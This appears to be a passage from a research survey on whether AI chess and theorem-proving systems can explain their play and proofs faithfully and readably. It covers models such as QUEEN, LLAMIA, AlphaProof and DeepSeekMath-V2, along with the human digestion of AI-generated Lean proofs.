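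The evidence of a decline is strongest for faithfulness. When the reasoning never mentions the move that the model plays, it can't be a full account of how the model chose it. Reasoning that leads to the move can also be unfaithful, because the model may have picked the move first and then written reasoning to fit it. Dionisopoulos and colleagues didn't test whether editing the reasoning changed the moves, so the whole-line model's reasoning may have been consistent with its moves without being faithful.

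More thorough reasoning doesn't guarantee better play either. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained two models on 1,000 reasoning traces from o3 before reinforcement learning. The models' reasoning became much more thorough, but their accuracy on puzzles still levelled off at around 25–30%, and one did worse than it had without the traces.

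### Beyond the claims an engine can check

VPS removed the trade-off for the claims it rewarded. Those claims had to fit a template, and the engine had to supply the right values. With the engine's analysis prepared in advance, VPS lengthened each training step only slightly, from 610 to about 630 seconds.

A chess teacher would instead say things like "the bishop has no good squares" or "Black should trade queens before attacking." An engine can evaluate whether trading queens is good, but it can't determine whether "your king is exposed" is why the trade is good or whether a student will understand that explanation.

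Developers could extend the list of checkable claims. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) proposes that a model write out the position at points along each line it calculates, so that a program can check whether it has kept track of the pieces. Projects such as *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) and *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) aim more directly at models that can explain their play. Programs will still be unable to score some claims, and it matters whether those claims improve along with the scored ones, as the unrewarded claims did in arithmetic.

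Researchers could test this by leaving some of the checkable claims unrewarded. They would train copies of one model in three ways: on outcomes only, with rewards for every kind of claim, and with rewards for all claims except, say, captures and continuations. They would then compare the copies at equal playing strength, counting false claims and missing ones separately. If the unrewarded claims improved almost as much as the rewarded ones, claims that nobody can check might benefit too. If they stayed as poor as under outcome-only training, process rewards would probably help only with claims that a checker can verify. Repeating the experiment with single-move and whole-line data would show how much the result depends on what the model learned first.

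The experiment would also need human players who are weaker than the model but able to follow its lines. Each player would see a position, two plausible moves and an explanation for one of the moves, and that move would be wrong half the time. The experiment would test whether the explanation helps players choose correctly.

*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) shows why the test has to include wrong moves. GPT-4.1-mini explained its moves in 200 endgame puzzles. After Parfenova removed direct mentions of the moves, the same model could identify the move it had chosen from the remaining text 38–40% of the time, but the correct move only 6–9% of the time. Other models identified the chosen move far less often, so the explanations may have helped mainly a model with the same habits. In rook endings, the chosen move was easier to guess from explanations that used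 the expected chess vocabulary than from those that didn't (52% compared with 40%), but it was correct less often (9% compared with 14%).

Parfenova also gave a model explanations taken from other puzzles, and these often made it rank the correct move lower. The human test should include mismatched explanations and positions with no explanation. Without them, we couldn't tell whether players did well because they were already good at chess, or did badly because any confident explanation would have distracted them.

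## Chess: whether a strong player can be taught to explain itself

The language models in those experiments could describe their moves, however badly, but a chess network given a position returns only a probability for each legal move and the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Still, such networks do seem to contain much of what a chess teacher would want to say. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its internal activity. The difficulty is putting that knowledge into words and making sure the words are true.

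### Asking the player for its reasons

The simplest method is to train a language model to play without writing out its reasoning, then ask it why it chose a move. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a 2026 LessWrong post, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. Both models were trained to answer without written working on four tasks: easy chess puzzles, sorting numbers, a table lookup and a small invented game.

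In the lookup, one table gives a number for each symbol and another gives a colour for each number. If alpha is 9 and beta is 4, the right answer is the colour listed for 5. The instructions never mention subtraction, and the tables change every time, so a model that answers correctly has almost certainly subtracted one number from the other. The researchers can then compare the model's stated reason with that step.

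In the invented game, Hot Square Capture, each player has one piece on a 4×4 board and moves it one square at a time. A piece can capture only from a "hot" square, and the hot squares form a checkerboard pattern.

Both models got better at their tasks, but their explanations of chess and Hot Square Capture did not improve to match. One model's explanation gave a false rule, that a move is valid if the square between the two pieces is hot. The models' explanations sometimes included the correct sorting rule, but this may have been a guess. In a version of the lookup that used addition, a model's explanations often gave the right rule after training, but they had done so about as often before.

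The researchers used GRPO to train both models on Hot Square Capture again, this time letting them reason freely in writing before each move. Both learned to play, but neither learned to state the correct rules. After training, gpt-oss-20b still wrote that it didn't know them. A commenter on the post suggested this was because the model had never earned a higher reward for writing "I know the rules." The result resembles the loss of reasoning quality that outcome-only training caused in chess, though the models could not have read about Hot Square Capture.

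The models may also have had no rule to state. Hot Square Capture has only 480 positions, so a model could learn much of the game as a list of positions and the good moves for each. The researchers acknowledge that their training was narrow and that the models often did worse when a task changed slightly, such as having to insert a new number into a sorted list. Both models were small, and one reader expected different results from larger, more recent ones.

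After long training on puzzles, the models tended to answer any question about chess with a move. The researchers mixed ordinary instructions into the training to prevent this, but the models' explanations still got worse. The models may therefore have given false reasons because they had generally lost the ability to talk about chess, and not only because they couldn't explain particular moves.

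The researchers propose training the silent chess model to write explanations that a judge checks against the board, but they haven't tried it. A model could pass that check with true statements that had nothing to do with why it chose the move.

### Putting an engine's analysis into words

Another method is to have a second model write the explanations and train the player to imitate them. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* describes C1, a 4B model trained this way. Stockfish first finds the best line of play for a puzzle. Gemini-3-Flash then has to explain that line as if it were discovering the solution. Like the translator in the decoupled prover-verifier game, Gemini explains an answer it already has. C1 doesn't have the answer when it writes, so its text can still influence its move.

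C1 learned from about 40,000 of these explanations, then trained on other puzzles with RLVR, which rewarded only the right first move. Its accuracy rose from almost nothing to 40.9% after SFT and 48.1% after RLVR. Gemini-3-Flash scored 40.8%. On the 100 hardest puzzles, however, C1's score fell from 26 to 22 after RLVR. The four-puzzle drop could easily be chance, but the researchers suspect that the written explanations of hard puzzles don't capture why the moves work.

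First-move accuracy was used as a stand-in for the quality of the reasoning, so these results provide little evidence about C1's explanations. The pretence of discovery did help C1 play, since removing it in a smaller experiment lowered accuracy from 20.1% to 16.3%, but it is unclear whether it makes explanations more honest.

### Connecting a language model to a chess network

In October 2026, researchers at Princeton presented QUEEN, which gives a language model direct access to a chess network. Their paper, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, describes how they joined SmolLM3-3B, a small general-purpose language model, to a 240-million-parameter version of the chess network Leela.

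Leela represents a position as 64 lists of numbers, one for each square, and updates them in 15 layers. The researchers added layers to the language model that let it consult these numbers as it writes. If $d$ is the language model's internal state and $e$ is Leela's representation of the board, an added layer computes

$$d \leftarrow d + \tanh(\alpha)\,\mathrm{Attention}(d,e)$$

The number $\alpha$ starts at 0, so at first the new layers have no effect. Training then gradually gives them more influence.

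To teach the language model what Leela's numbers mean, the researchers trained the new layers on questions whose answers a program could generate and check. The training had four stages, and the questions in the last two were about the position after a sequence of one to eight moves.

| Stage | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces now | Which pieces are on the g-file? | 99.97% |
| Possible moves now | Which pieces can check the black king? | 98.97% |
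| Pieces later | After bishop to h4, which pieces are on the fourth rank? | 99.97% |
| Possible moves later | After pawn to e4, which pieces attack or defend d5? | 96.07% |

GPT-5.6-Sol then wrote sample explanations for 15,000 positions, at a cost of about $650. The researchers kept the 8,602 explanations that recommended neither an illegal move nor a mistake, which they define as a move that lowers the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points. After SFT on these explanations, the model avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of tactical puzzles. The figure was 9.7% for a version that received the position as text instead of through Leela, and 1.3% for one trained without the questions.

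### Searching, explaining, merging and retraining

The researchers then improved the model in seven rounds, each starting from about 400,000 positions. For each position, the process had five steps:

1. The model explains the position and suggests three moves. If Stockfish rejects all three, the researchers replace the worst with Stockfish's best move.
2. The model explains the position that follows each move.
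3. If one of these explanations recommends a mistake, the process restarts from that later position, for up to five attempts.
4. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one for the position where the search started.
5. Stockfish compares the line of play in the merged explanation with the model's original line. The merged explanation stays only if its move is better at the point where the two lines first differ.

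Qwen doesn't choose the best move itself. If $V(p_m)$ is the model's evaluation of the position after move $m$, from the opponent's point of view, the merged explanation has to recommend

$$m^*=\arg\max_m\big(-V(p_m)\big)$$

Suppose the three moves leave the opponent with evaluations of −0.6, +0.1 and +0.9 pawns. The first is best, because it puts the player 0.6 pawns ahead. A chess engine passes numbers back from later positions in the same way, but here the explanations are passed back too.

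The model then learns by SFT to write the merged explanation without the search. It imitates selected texts and receives no reward, so this isn't RLVR. But Stockfish still serves as an automatic checker, because it determines which texts are used for training.

QUEEN's estimated rating over the rounds went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and finally 2697. Each estimate came from 32 games against chess engines and is uncertain by very roughly 100 points either way, so the drop from 2539 to 2434 may not be real. The final rating is close to 2730, the median blitz rating of grandmasters on Lichess.

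The model's strength didn't depend on having a frontier model write the first examples. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.6-Sol's explanations with templates filled in from Stockfish's analysis, the model started at 2115 and reached 2497 three rounds later.

### Good lines, false concepts

The researchers compared QUEEN with other models on 1,000 tactical puzzles and had GPT-5.6-Sol grade the explanations from 1 to 5. "Lines" is the judge's score for the moves and variations discussed, and "concepts" is its score for claims about forks, pins, plans and the like.

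| Model | Rating | First move not a mistake | Whole line free of mistakes | Lines | Concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1 | Lost all 32 games | 43.2% | Not tested | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

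QUEEN clearly leads on the first move, but its lead on whole lines is small enough to be due to chance. It also did best on 1,000 ordinary positions from human games, where its first move avoided a mistake 97.1% of the time.

QUEEN scored low on concepts. Its rating is 875 points higher than Luna's, yet the judge found its concepts slightly less accurate. On the judge's scale, a 3 means the explanation is generally right but makes serious false claims about patterns, and a 2 means it is mostly false claims. The paper concludes that QUEEN's prose is about as coherent as that of frontier models, but this is true only of the lines, not the concepts.

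GPT-5.6-Sol graded its own explanations as well as the others', so its score of 3.61 may be too generous. Self-grading can't explain why Gemini also scored higher than QUEEN. The judge had Stockfish's best lines and an automatic check of the recommended line, but it had to rely more on its own understanding to grade concepts.

One of QUEEN's sample explanations includes the claim that Black's knight on f8 "is still on its starting square", but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. The recommended move, queen to c2, doesn't depend on this claim, so checking the moves can't reveal the error.

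The same gap affects the whole training process. Suppose an explanation describes a good move as a fork, although it attacks only one piece. Stockfish rates the move as good. Qwen is instructed not to add chess knowledge or repair the analysis. This keeps it from inventing analysis but also from correcting mistakes, so the false claim can end up in the merged explanation. If the merged line is better than the original, the text goes into the next round's training data, and the model learns to call such moves forks.

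Each round improves the moves by replacing weaker lines with stronger ones, but no step compares a false concept with a true one. The questions in the first stage of training covered which pieces attack which squares, and a program could use the same facts to reject a false claim of a fork. A check for "useful diagonal" or "strong outpost" would be much harder to write.

### Whether QUEEN's reasons are its own

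The researchers worried that QUEEN might reconstruct Leela's preferred move and then attach an explanation to it. They tested this on 1,000 positions in which at least five moves had expected win rates within 3% of the best. QUEEN chose Leela's move in 46.2% of them and a different one in 53.8%, including 14.7% in which its move was outside Leela's top five.

So QUEEN doesn't simply copy Leela's first choice. But the researchers chose these positions to reveal QUEEN's preferences, and several moves in each are almost equally good, so a small random error in copying could produce a different move without weakening play much. The two would probably differ less often in positions where one move is clearly best.

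Disagreement with Leela also can't establish faithfulness, which depends on how QUEEN's explanation relates to its own choice of move. QUEEN could choose a move that Leela would not play before writing any reasoning, then produce a justification that had no part in the choice. It could also agree with Leela every time and still reach its moves through the reasoning it writes.

The order of the text is a reason for doubt. In the sample explanation, QUEEN describes the position, names the best move, and then discusses the two alternatives. That discussion came too late to influence the choice, though the description might have influenced it. Researchers could test this by editing the description and checking whether the move changes, as Kim and colleagues did with their chess models.

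Researchers could also remove the moves from QUEEN's explanations, as Parfenova did with GPT-4.1-mini's. In that study, Llama-3.3-70B identified the chosen move 4.7% of the time from the position alone, 7.3% when it also had the edited explanation and 68% when it had the original. The explanations named the move but contained little else that helped identify it.

### The cost of passing chess knowledge through text

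QUEEN receives Leela's internal numbers, whereas most systems that combine a language model with an engine pass on the engine's analysis as text. In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference the internal numbers make. They gave two copies of Qwen3-14B access to BT4, another Leela network, and trained both with the same data and rewards. When either copy queried BT4 about a position, it received a short text listing BT4's top moves with their probabilities and evaluations. One copy, called LLAMIA, also received 32 lists of numbers derived from BT4's internal state.

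The researchers call the resulting difference in performance the "verbalization debt".

| Task | Measure | Text only | Text and internal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a human player's move | Moves matched | 45% | 53% |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty | Rank correlation | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Rank puzzles by how interesting people find them | Rank correlation | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explain a move | Word overlap with human explanations | 33.2 | 45.8 |
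| Comment on a whole game | Judge's score, from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The debt was smallest for predicting moves, where a list of good moves already contains much of the answer. Using a larger language model didn't remove the debt. A 4B model given BT4's internal state scored 0.38 on interesting puzzles and 0.52 on commentary, beating the 14B model given only text.

The extra numbers helped because of what they contained. When the researchers replaced 8 of the 32 lists with lists from unrelated examples, the commentary score fell from 0.75 to 0.63. The score was still 0.73 when they removed the text and kept only the internal state.

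The two copies also used BT4 differently. According to a language model that classified their behaviour, LLAMIA's most common approach to commentary was to try a different move, query BT4 on the resulting position and compare the two moves. The text-only copy mostly followed BT4's recommendation, whatever the task. Explaining why one move is better than another requires that kind of comparison, so this may be part of why LLAMIA's commentary was better.

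These results measure the loss from one kind of text, about 150 tokens long. Rewording the engine's statistics doesn't seem to help much, since a fixed template scored 0.31 for commentary and GPT-5's rewrite of it scored 0.39. But a text that included the probability of every legal move might lose less. Harini and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that text is a structural bottleneck.

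LLAMIA's reward during training was the same kind of judge's score, which is another reason to be cautious about the commentary score. The model may have learned to write what the judge scores highly without explaining the game better. But its explanations of single moves also overlapped more with human ones, and that measure wasn't part of the reward.

People also preferred LLAMIA's commentary. Twelve players rated 1700 or higher chose it in 72.2% of 180 comparisons. They rated it 1.7 points higher for insight and 1.1 points higher for accuracy. The paper calls the two systems' factual accuracy comparable, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.1-point gap. The players judged the commentary without using it to choose moves, so persuasive mistakes could have affected their judgements, just as they affect raters in RLHF.

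### Grandmasters who learned from examples

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players might not have. It tested whether people could use what the network had learned, but did not include written explanations.

They represented a concept as a direction in the network's internal space. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse line that it had considered. Let $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ be the network's internal activity after $t$ moves of the better and worse lines. They then solved

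$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t\le T$$

The constraints require the concept to be at least as strong throughout the better line, and the minimisation keeps $v$ simple by setting most of its entries to zero. (For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.)

The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero didn't already know it and could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidate directions. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because those concepts fitted human games at least as well as AlphaZero's. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both steps.

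Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
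|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

The evidence is weaker than it appears from the paper's statistics. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but with 8 gains, 3 ties and 2 losses, the usual calculation gives a standard error of at least 0.3. There was also no comparison group that studied other AlphaZero positions, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, though they think players this strong are less susceptible to it. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

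One puzzle shows why the researchers avoided written explanations. A grandmaster wanted to move a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen several moves later. The familiar advice to "provoke a weakness" describes the move correctly, but it wouldn't tell a player when to do it. The researchers admit that their own descriptions may not capture the concepts fully.

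### How much survives, and at what cost

Chess strength transfers into language better than chess concepts do. QUEEN is still weaker than Leela, which its researchers attribute to verbalization debt. Harini and colleagues rate Leela's BT4 network at about 2810 when it plays without search. If that rating were comparable with QUEEN's 2697, the difference would be about 110 points, and QUEEN would score about 34% in games between them. This estimate is rough because the ratings come from different tests and QUEEN uses a newer network than BT4.

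QUEEN loses strength because it has to state its move in the same text as its explanation. A developer could avoid the loss by playing Leela's move and asking the language model to justify it, as LLAMIA does with moves that someone else has played. The explanation would then justify the move without describing how it was chosen, and the concepts it cites would still have to be correct.

The judge scored QUEEN's discussion of lines as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's, but scored its concepts 0.85 points lower on a five-point scale. More playing strength alone is unlikely to close that gap, since it remained after seven rounds that added 915 rating points. The evidence from people is even more limited. Players preferred LLAMIA's commentary, and grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves, but neither study tested whether a written explanation helped anyone find a better move.

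## Proofs checked by computer: whether readers can still follow them

A proof checker tests every step of an argument as well as the conclusion, so it leaves less room for false explanations than a chess engine like Stockfish, which can reject a bad move but not a false claim that the move is a fork. A formal proof with no errors can still be unreadable. In late 2026, mathematicians received hundreds of machine-written proofs at once, a few of them backed by millions of lines of code.

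### What a proof checker verifies

The idea of a formal proof is about a century old. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements $A_1,\dots,A_n$ that ends with the theorem. Each $A_i$ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, $A_j$ and $A_j \Rightarrow A_i$. Checking such a list takes no insight, so a computer can do it. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article written this way. Ordinary proofs skip most of the steps and rely on the reader to fill them in.

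Lean is a programming language that makes formal proofs practical to write. Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, next to a plain-language version.

| Lean | In words |
|---|---|
| `theorem even_sum (m n : ℕ)` | Let m and n be whole numbers. |
| `(hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a)` | Suppose m is twice some number, |
| `(hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :` | and n is twice some number. |
| `∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by` | Then m + n is also twice some number. |
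| `obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm` | Proof: write m as 2a |
| `obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn` | and n as 2b. |
| `exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩` | Then m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is twice a + b. |

Lean expands these lines into a more detailed proof, which a fairly small program called the kernel checks against the rules of Lean's logic. If the theorem claimed that m + n + 1 is even, Lean would reject the proof.

The word `omega` calls an automatic procedure for simple arithmetic. The plain version shows why the last step works, while the Lean version leaves that to the procedure. A long proof may contain thousands of such calls, so a person could read every line without seeing why the theorem is true. Lean also ignores comments, so a proof can pass even if a comment misdescribes a step.

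### What it leaves to people

Lean can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog:

`∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`

This statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the statement required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

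Experts can usually spot such slips in two lines of code, but some statements depend on far more. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false and therefore impossible to prove.

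A Lean file can also prove something other than the paper's main result. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code proves the main result in these cases, but a reader who saw the code next to the paper might easily assume that it does.

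The certificates are still valuable. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three OpenAI papers, none of which had Lean code. The kernel can also contain mistakes. In August 2026, Lean's developers reported one that could have let a false proof through. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, therefore recommends running a proof through several different kernels.

### Training on Lean's verdicts

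Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof by rewarding it for proofs that Lean accepted. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe the method in the *Nature* paper *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. A language model first turned about a million ordinary mathematics problems into about 80 million formal statements. Many of these statements differed from the original problems, but AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving them.

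AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic (a command such as `obtain` or `omega`) at a time. A neural network receives what remains to be proved and suggests tactics, Lean carries them out, and a search similar to AlphaZero's explores the most promising ones. When Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, the network trains on it.

Each tactic subtracts one point, so a proof with 5 steps in a row scores −5 and one with 20 scores −20. This favours short proofs, whether or not anyone can follow them. It may even make proofs less clear, because one call to an automatic procedure loses fewer points than three tactics that spell out the reasoning.

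At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, after people had translated them into Lean. It spent days training on variants of each problem it solved. Timothy Gowers, one of the two mathematicians who marked the solutions, was impressed by an unexpected construction in one of them. An expert could therefore find a new idea in a proof by a system trained only on whether Lean accepted its proofs, at least when the proof was the length of an Olympiad solution.

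Research proofs are harder to learn from. In *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (Xena, 2026), Buzzard writes that the deepest AI proofs have typically come with a badly written paper or none at all. Some also come with a complete Lean proof, which he says gives "little clue as to where the ideas came from".

### Rewarding proofs in ordinary language

DeepSeek took a different approach in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Its model writes proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check, so a verifier model has to grade them. Because the verifier model can be wrong, DeepSeek also trained a model to check its criticisms. The training has five steps:

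1. Experts grade machine-written proofs of competition problems. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or missing details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw gets 0.
2. The verifier model learns to write a critique of each proof and then a grade. Its reward rises as its grade gets closer to the experts'.
3. A second model, the meta-verifier, checks whether the errors in the critique exist and justify the grade. Without it, the verifier model could give a bad proof the right grade for an invented reason.
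4. The prover writes a proof and then a critique of its own proof. It earns points for both.
5. The improved prover produces harder cases for the verifier model to learn from. Experts label these at first, but in the last rounds the system labels them itself by comparing many critiques.

Leaving out a check on the format, the prover's reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{critique}}$$

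Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw, so $R_{\text{proof}}=0$. The prover earns 0.24 if it identifies the flaw and scores its own proof 0, but nothing if it calls the proof perfect. A complete proof with an accurate critique earns 1. The reward therefore favors admitting failure over falsely claiming success, but favors solving the problem much more.

The meta-verifier raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier model's grades stayed just as accurate. With a lot of computing time, the finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

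This reward reflects a reader's needs better than AlphaProof's because a proof with missing details loses half its marks. But details count as missing only if the verifier model flags them, and that model is about as capable as the prover. In the prover-verifier game, training with a verifier that strong left the solutions hard for people to read. The competition scores measure whether DeepSeek's proofs are correct, not whether people find them clear.

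### Shortening a formal proof

Another option is to leave the prover unchanged and simplify its proofs afterwards. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a model for this in *ProofOptimizer*. The model suggests shorter versions of a Lean proof, Lean discards any that no longer work, and the model learns from the rest, without human examples. After training, the model repeatedly shortens its own best result.

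ProofOptimizer, a language model trained to simplify Lean proofs, cut the length of machine-written proofs by 87% on miniF2F, a set of mostly competition problems, and by 57% on problems from the Putnam competition. It also shortened proofs of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems by Seed-Prover, a ByteDance system, by 49%. The shorter proofs tended to run faster in Lean.

Removing dead ends and unused steps must help a reader, but other ways of shortening a proof don't. In the proof about even numbers, the last line could have been `exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩`, which names the rule the step relies on, that 2(a + b) equals 2a + 2b. A model trained to shorten proofs would replace this line with `omega`, which hides the rule. Length is therefore a poor measure of clarity, and a proof of several thousand lines is still daunting at half the length.

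In October 2026, Ioannis Tsiokos used GPT-6 Astra to find Chair44, a three-dimensional shape whose copies fill space but never in a repeating pattern. *Illustration beyond Proof* (Stange and Harriss, 2026) reports that Tsiokos published a 61-page paper and said he understood the intuitive geometric argument but not the mathematics. Chaim Goodman-Strauss, a mathematician who is an expert on such tilings, reduced the argument to eight pages.

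That is also a cut of 87%, but Goodman-Strauss achieved it by organising the proof around a diagram rather than by compressing the steps. The diagram uses matching arrows to show how the pieces combine into larger ones, and a reader who understands it can see why the pattern never repeats. ProofOptimizer's reward would not lead it to search for a diagram like this.

### Rewriting a proof can reveal a stronger result

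Sendov's conjecture is that if all of a polynomial's zeros lie within distance 1 of the origin, then each zero is within distance 1 of a point where the polynomial's derivative is zero. By 2020, mathematicians had proved this for degrees up to 8 and for all sufficiently high degrees. Lech Mazur proved the remaining cases in August 2026 with an AI tool and a proof checked in Lean.

Terence Tao, who had already proved the conjecture for high degrees, then rewrote the proof for human readers. In *A digestion of the proof of Sendov's conjecture* (Tao, 2026), he reports that this took several days of work, partly with heavy AI help and partly with pen and paper. He simplified the argument, connected it to earlier work and brought out the main ideas. The finished proof is surprisingly elementary, with a classical inequality as its deepest ingredient.

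Tao also found that the argument proves a stronger conjecture, by Phelps and Rodriguez. The Lean certificate didn't reveal this, because it confirms only the statement someone gives it. Someone had to understand the proof well enough to notice that it proved more. In this case, the readable version took several days of an expert's time, but it was just as correct and gave a stronger result.

### The Aaronson-Ambainis and Hirsch proofs

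Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had conjectured that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs, provided that speed means how rarely the computer reads the input. They reduced this to a question about polynomials. Take a formula that turns a string of bits into a number between 0 and 1, such as

$$f(x)=0.1+0.5x_4+0.2x_1x_2+0.1x_3$$

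Flipping $x_4$ always changes the value by 0.5, while flipping $x_3$ changes it by only 0.1. The conjecture was that if the value varies enough and no product in the formula involves too many bits, at least one bit must have a substantial effect, however long the string is.

PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running an Anthropic model, produced a complete proof on the third day of its run. Lean accepted it. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan then read the proof, sent comments and wrote a shorter exposition for experts. They were among the people best prepared to follow it because they had proved a special case in August.

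PSI announced the proof on 6 November, and the exposition was available when Aaronson (2026) wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* two days later. He had known about the proof for several weeks, so the four probably needed weeks rather than months. He hadn't yet understood the proof himself, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had "already gone over it and understood it".

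The disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture shows an earlier stage of the process. The conjecture concerns polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. It says that the number of edges needed to get from one corner to another never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of sides and dimensions. OpenAI released the disproof on 24 November. In *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, Faisal (2026) attributes it to an unnamed internal model and reports that six days after the release, Lean had checked the proofs but no person had.

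Gil Kalai, who ran an online collaboration on the problem in 2010, was delighted by the result. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026), he mentions emails among experts and an online seminar that Jesús De Loera was planning. So four days after the release, experts were still arranging to study the proof, and nobody had yet rewritten it for readers.

The theorem was already useful, though. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts and her colleagues had shown that the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programming problems, can run in polynomial time if certain small changes are made to the problem. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) combines this result with the disproof, which rules out polynomial time for the traditional version of the method that walks along the edges. Huiberts therefore concluded, without looking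 at the new proof, that the small changes provably speed the method up.

### When the prose is as long as the code

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had obtained with Claude. According to Cutts, Alpöge published a four-page summary and 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent mathematicians and Lean's developer community verified the formal proof. Cutts estimates that just reading the code would take more than 3,500 eight-hour days.

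There was a prose version, but it was 250,000 pages long, an average of one page for every 68 lines of code. Alpöge considered it "slop" and thought it would be wrong to dump it on other mathematicians. Translating a proof into sentences is therefore only a small part of making it readable. Tao and Goodman-Strauss also decided which ideas mattered and found simpler ways to present them. They didn't have to report how the model found its proof, so they could use ideas that weren't in the model's version.

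### Whether a certificate is enough

Huiberts accepted the Hirsch result because it came with a Lean certificate. This is the most practical form of the view that certified correctness is enough. Someone who needs to know whether a theorem is true, to build on it or to stop trying to prove the opposite, can rely on the certificate. Human proofs are arguably a weaker guarantee, since even De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, concede that such proofs often contain gaps, hidden assumptions and small mistakes.

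Jordan Ellenberg took the opposite view a year before Alpöge's announcement. Asked about the prospect of a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he denied that it would be a proof and said, "I just don't care that that exists". He thinks the point of a proof is to produce understanding. Bessis (2026) opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with a similar remark by the geometer Bill Thurston, that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

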